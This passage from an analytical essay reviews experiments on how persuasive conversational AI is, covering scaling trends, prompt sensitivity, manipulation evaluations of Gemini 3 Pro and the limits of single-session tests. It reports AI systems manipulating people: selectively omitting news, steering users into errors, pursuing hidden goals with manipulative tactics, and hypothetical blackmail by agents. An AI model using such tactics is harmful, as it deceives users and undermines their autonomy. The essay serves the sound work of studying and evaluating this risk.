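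Barnes also guessed that persuasion would rely mostly on standard rhetoric, fake empathy and appearing to belong to the target's group, with little need for careful argument. In the *Levers* experiments, the most persuasive strategy was to make factual claims. But many of those claims were wrong, so sounding knowledgeable may have mattered more than being accurate.

Nobody has directly tested whether an AI can meet Barnes's definition of highly competent persuasion. Becoming someone's most trusted source is much harder than changing their mind about pensions, and the definition assumes the person has been warned that the AI may lie. In Orchinik and Rand's experiment, a short warning roughly halved the AI's effect. The two moderate kinds of persuasion look closer to being achieved. People become attached to warm models within a month, and many follow an AI's answers when they can't check them,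 but researchers haven't shown that this gives an AI as much influence over someone's opinions as a partner has.

### Is AI persuasion already superhuman?

Conversational AI is already more persuasive than people in one narrow sense. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasive each of the 275 people in their first two experiments was. The most persuasive, a coached debater, moved opinions by an estimated 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for the AI. The researchers adjusted each person's score towards their group's average because nobody had enough conversations for a precise measurement. Without that adjustment, a few people scored above the AI, but no more than would be expected by chance.

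In the same experiments, 52% of people who initially opposed the AI's position still didn't support it afterwards, so the AI was far from "superhuman" in the sense of being able to talk anyone into anything. A chess program that is better than every human will beat nearly all of them because the rules guarantee that better moves win, but even the best persuader can fail because there may be no argument that would change a particular person's mind.

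Gausen describes AI systems as "superhuman" at extracting secrets, a skill that is different from persuasion but could help a persuader learn about a target. This result comes from experiments with 16,000 people, using games that gave people an incentive not to share information with an AI.

### Training on whether people change their minds

Developers could train a model directly to change opinions but have hardly tried. Barnes calculates that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute conversations. That is more than 500 times as many as Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their reward model.

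More data wouldn't help that method much. The reward model chose among about 12 replies and added 0.6 points to the persuasiveness of commercial models. If its predictions correlated with the replies' true effects at 0.3, perfect predictions would add 2 points. A larger gain would have to come from training the language model to write different replies, as reinforcement learning does. Researchers have tried this mainly on simulated targets, where it produced big improvements, so the potential gain with real people is still unknown.

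The main difficulty in training a persuasive model is choosing what to reward. Opinion ratings taken right after a conversation are easy to collect, but a model trained on them may learn to produce agreement that fades by the next day. Barnes acknowledges this problem and says developers could instead reward opinion changes that last several days. The company behind a popular assistant might not need to pay for surveys, because it could see what users say and buy in the following weeks.

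The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers may unintentionally reward manipulation when they train models on users' ratings.

### More words, voices and faces

The AI's ability to write quickly probably explains much of its lead over human experts, but this advantage may have little room left to grow. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI averaged 294 words per reply, or about 1,760 words over a typical six-turn conversation. Reading that much at 240 words a minute takes more than seven of the conversation's 14 minutes. An AI that wrote twice as much would leave people no time to reply. It could still become more persuasive by choosing better facts or holding people's attention for longer.

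Voices and simulated faces might help with both. In the shopping experiment on packaging, speaking avatars led people to make greener choices while a text chatbot had no effect. But listening is slower than reading, and earlier research found that political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text.

Barnes suggests that an AI could also make fake videos as evidence, and that these might sway even people who know they could be fake. Barnes also gives a good counterargument, that people have long been able to fake photographs without causing much harm. However, faking a photograph used to take skill and time, whereas an AI could produce a new video in response to each objection.

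### Control over what else a person reads

An assistant that summarises the news can influence someone without arguing with them. Suppose a woman would normally see 20 articles a month about a rent cap, ten for and ten against, and each moves her half a point towards its side, so they cancel out. If her assistant leaves out four of the articles against the cap, she moves 2 points in favour, even though everything she reads is accurate.

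The strongest evidence for this kind of influence comes from tasks where people depend on an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 108 people spent 30 minutes on realistic tasks involving 40,000 words of documents. An AI that tried to cause mistakes raised their error rate by 40 percentage points. In another experiment, 1,506 people wrote about social media for five minutes with biased AI suggestions. Their own views moved by 13 points, and fewer than 30% noticed the bias.

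These people had no other source, which is rarely true outside an experiment. The woman with the biased assistant may also watch television and talk to her neighbours, and a journalist who compared its summaries with the original articles could expose the pattern. These protections would weaken if people did most of their reading through one product. According to the report, AI browsers could also give a system more influence over what users do, and AI agents can act as well as talk, for example by buying a present for a target or blackmailing them.

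### Did evolution make people hard to manipulate?

Barnes argues from evolution that persuasion has limits. Our ancestors gained from manipulating others and lost when they were manipulated themselves. People who did whatever a stranger suggested would have fared badly, so we shouldn't expect humans to have simple weaknesses that an untrusted speaker can exploit in a short conversation. The essay adds that MKUltra, a secret American programme, looked for extreme methods of manipulation without much success, although Barnes doubts that it was well run. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017.

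This argument applies to important decisions and untrusted sources. It doesn't show that people resist a source they have learned to trust, and a companion or assistant would persuade by earning trust. It also doesn't rule out gradual influence over matters that seem unimportant, such as museum policy.

Evolved defences could also fail when the signals they depend on change. For most of history, someone who could produce dozens of detailed claims on demand probably knew the subject. An AI can now do this whether or not the claims are true. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how strongly people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. People felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

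People still compared what they heard with what they already believed, which may be why so many opponents didn't change their minds. The evolutionary argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that an AI will find a trick that works on everyone, but it is weaker evidence against steady influence from a source that sounds knowledgeable.

### Settled opinions, fading effects and rival AIs

Most adults have already made up their minds about the best-known politicians, and better arguments may not change that. Persuasion may have more effect on the thousands of policy questions that few voters have thought about, and on the thousands of products that few people feel strongly about. A persuader could also get existing supporters to act without changing their opinions, as in the petition experiments.

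A more general limit is that persuasive effects fade. But Barnes points out that an AI doesn't have to persuade someone permanently if they keep coming back to it before the effect wears off.

Competition between AIs could cancel out much of their effect. If two equally persuasive AIs reach the same voters and move them by 10 points in opposite directions, the average doesn't change. If one side's AI reaches 60% of voters and the other's reaches the remaining 40%, the first side gains 2 points overall. If both AIs become twice as persuasive, that gain rises to 4 points. Reaching more voters than the other side therefore becomes more valuable as AI becomes more persuasive, even when both sides have the same technology.

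Access to persuasive AI may depend on the companies that make the models. Hackenburg and colleagues note that these companies could give one side of a contest an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Cheap AI might instead help small charities and local campaigns compete with richer opponents. Both could happen, since a charity that relies on a company's model is also subject to that company's rules.

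### Reaching people in the first place

For mass persuasion, the number of people who see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research showing that pieces of online content differ far more in how much exposure they get than in how persuasive they are. They also expect platforms to check users' identities more strictly as AI improves, which would make it harder for persuasive bots to reach people.

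Evidence from outside the laboratory fits this view so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or works better than content made by humans. AI companies that investigated influence operations on their own services found few signs that people had shared the material widely. Of the content that social media users saw flagged as misleading, only about 1% was classified as AI-generated. However, detection is imperfect, and these figures mostly describe public posts, which outsiders can count much more easily than private conversations.

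None of these barriers would stop a company that already runs a popular assistant. Barnes's argument about time is strongest in this case, which is also the case that campaign experiments resemble least.

### What current trends predict

In the *Levers* experiments, each tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a 1.6-point gain in persuasive effect, or 1.8 points among models with identical post-training. If compute grew fivefold every year, a tenfold increase would take about 17 months, and the persuasive effect of a conversation would grow by a little over one point a year. Doubling a 12-point effect through scale alone would take roughly 5 million to 30 million times as much compute.

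That forecast is uncertain because post-training can matter more than scale. One update to GPT-4o added 3.5 points, about as much as this trend predicts over three years. Changes in post-training could therefore cause sudden jumps in persuasiveness, or no jumps for years.

Results from the past two years don't show a clear rise in persuasiveness. In spring 2025, GPT-4.5 moved British opinions by about 15.5 points when prompted to persuade with information. The newer mix of models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested from October 2025 averaged 13.9 points with the same strategy. The two sets of experiments used different issues, so persuasiveness may have risen without showing up in these figures.

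The American experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le allow a slightly better comparison because both included Grok 4. The table shows how much more persuasive each company's model was than Grok 4 on the minimum wage, calculated from the effects reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*.

| Company | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +3.2 (Claude Sonnet 4) | +6.0 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
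| OpenAI | −1.0 (GPT-4.1) | +3.8 (GPT-5) |
| Google | +1.4 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | +2.9 (Gemini 3) |

All three companies' newer models did better, by 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points. But each change has a margin of error of about 5 points, and in August the chatbots argued only against the increase, while in November they argued both sides. This is weak evidence of progress, with no sign of a sudden leap.

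### Why newer models differ

Which model is most persuasive can depend on the prompt. In the November experiment, Chen, Kalla and Le told some models simply to persuade and others to rely on information. The table shows how many percentage points each version added to the share of people on its side.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
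| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 had the largest effect with one prompt and the smallest with the other. The information prompt that worked best in the *Levers* experiments had no overall advantage here, so a strategy that makes one generation of models more persuasive may make the next generation less persuasive.

To look for reasons, the researchers had another AI rate the chatbot's use of ten strategies in 4,790 conversations. Opinions moved more when the chatbot suggested a concrete action, such as calling a representative, and GPT-5 did this unusually often with the plain prompt. Opinions moved less when the chatbot directly challenged the person's position. Citing sources and numbers made no clear difference. These are only correlations, and the chatbot may have suggested actions because the person had already started to agree.

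This sensitivity to prompts makes forecasting harder. A test with a poor prompt can make a model look much less persuasive than it is, and testers can't know whether a better prompt exists.

### What an average on a 0–100 scale can hide

If people start at an average of 60 on this scale, even a perfect persuader could raise that average by only 40 points. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among people who initially leaned against its position but 3.7 among those who leaned towards it, perhaps partly because the second group had less room to move. As models improve, results could level off because people are nearing the top of the scale.

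The scale also stops at full agreement. Somebody who rates a cause at 100 may do nothing about it, or may give up a job for it. If an AI persuaded someone to go from doing nothing to giving up their job, their rating would still be 100.

A modest average shift can also greatly increase the number of people with extreme views. Suppose opinions follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. About 2.3% of people are above 90. If a conversation moves everyone up by 10 points, that share nearly triples to 6.7%.

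Rare reactions are even harder to detect. If none of the 1,000 people who talk to an AI in an experiment has an extreme reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. Among 700 million users, that would be about 2 million people. Persuasion experiments are designed to measure averages and can't rule out harm on that scale.

### How developers and public institutions test models

Gausen lists five kinds of test, roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

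- checking whether a model refuses requests to influence people
- having it talk to simulated users
- asking experts to try to make it misbehave
- studying records of real conversations
- running randomised experiments with people

Developers mostly use the first two kinds of test because they can repeat them often. These tests show what a model writes, but not whether that text would change a person's mind. The UK AI Security Institute, where Gausen works, has therefore run randomised experiments with nearly 100,000 people.

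Refusal tests can still reveal large differences between companies. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked recent models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, although the researchers did nothing to bypass its safeguards.

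Google tests how well its models manipulate people. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the risks covered by its safety framework, which sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could contribute to severe harm without extra safeguards. Google DeepMind (2026) explains that the level for manipulation concerns models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour through direct conversation. The company still describes it as exploratory. In November 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concluded that the model hadn't reached this level. Gemini 3 Pro was more effective at manipulation than non-AI material, but not significantly more effective than earlier models.

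That conclusion comes from nine experiments that Akbulut and colleagues ran with 10,101 people. Gemini 3 Pro tried to influence participants' views on public policy, how they would divide an investment between two funds, or which of two food supplements they preferred. Two versions of the model had the same hidden goal, but one was told to use manipulative tactics, while the other was given no such instruction and was told not to deceive. Participants could then back their choice with part of their bonus, for example by investing it or exchanging it for a trial of the supplement.

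In the policy conversations, the first version used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies and the second in 8.8%, yet the two were about equally effective. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs, while attacks on other groups were associated with more. A test that only counts manipulative tactics would therefore be a poor measure of a model's influence.

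The AI's effectiveness also varied by subject, and was highest on investments and lowest on supplements. In one comparison, the version without manipulative instructions was less effective than a set of cards at strengthening preferences people already had. The cards on supplements were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain these results, and participants also found the AI more repetitive on that subject. Whatever the reason, a developer can't assume that a model with little influence over health decisions will have little influence over financial ones.

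### Why these tests say little about months of contact

A test with one session can't measure how often people come back. If two models each move opinions by 5 points in a first conversation, they get the same score, even if people use one for a few minutes a month and the other for an hour a day. The model used daily has far more opportunity to influence its users. And if a new model is no more persuasive than the last one in such a test, users might still trust it more or let it choose their news.

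Akbulut and colleagues name companionship, romance and highly personalised influence among the areas they didn't test. Ethics is one obstacle to testing these, since researchers can't spend six months trying to make people dependent on an AI and then talk them into something harmful. They could try to change harmless opinions instead, but the results might not apply to decisions with serious consequences.

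Long trials are also slow. Companies want an answer before they release a model, and they often replace it within months. A six-month trial of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that began on its release in September 2025 would have ended after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Long trials are therefore more useful for learning how influence builds up in general than for approving a particular model.

Developers already have records of real conversations that span months. They can use them to check whether users ask for more advice over time or start repeating a model's opinions. But people choose how much they use AI, so the records alone can't show whether the AI caused these changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether the risks could rise sharply, as developers train models to persuade and users come to depend on them, or level off because of real-world complications.
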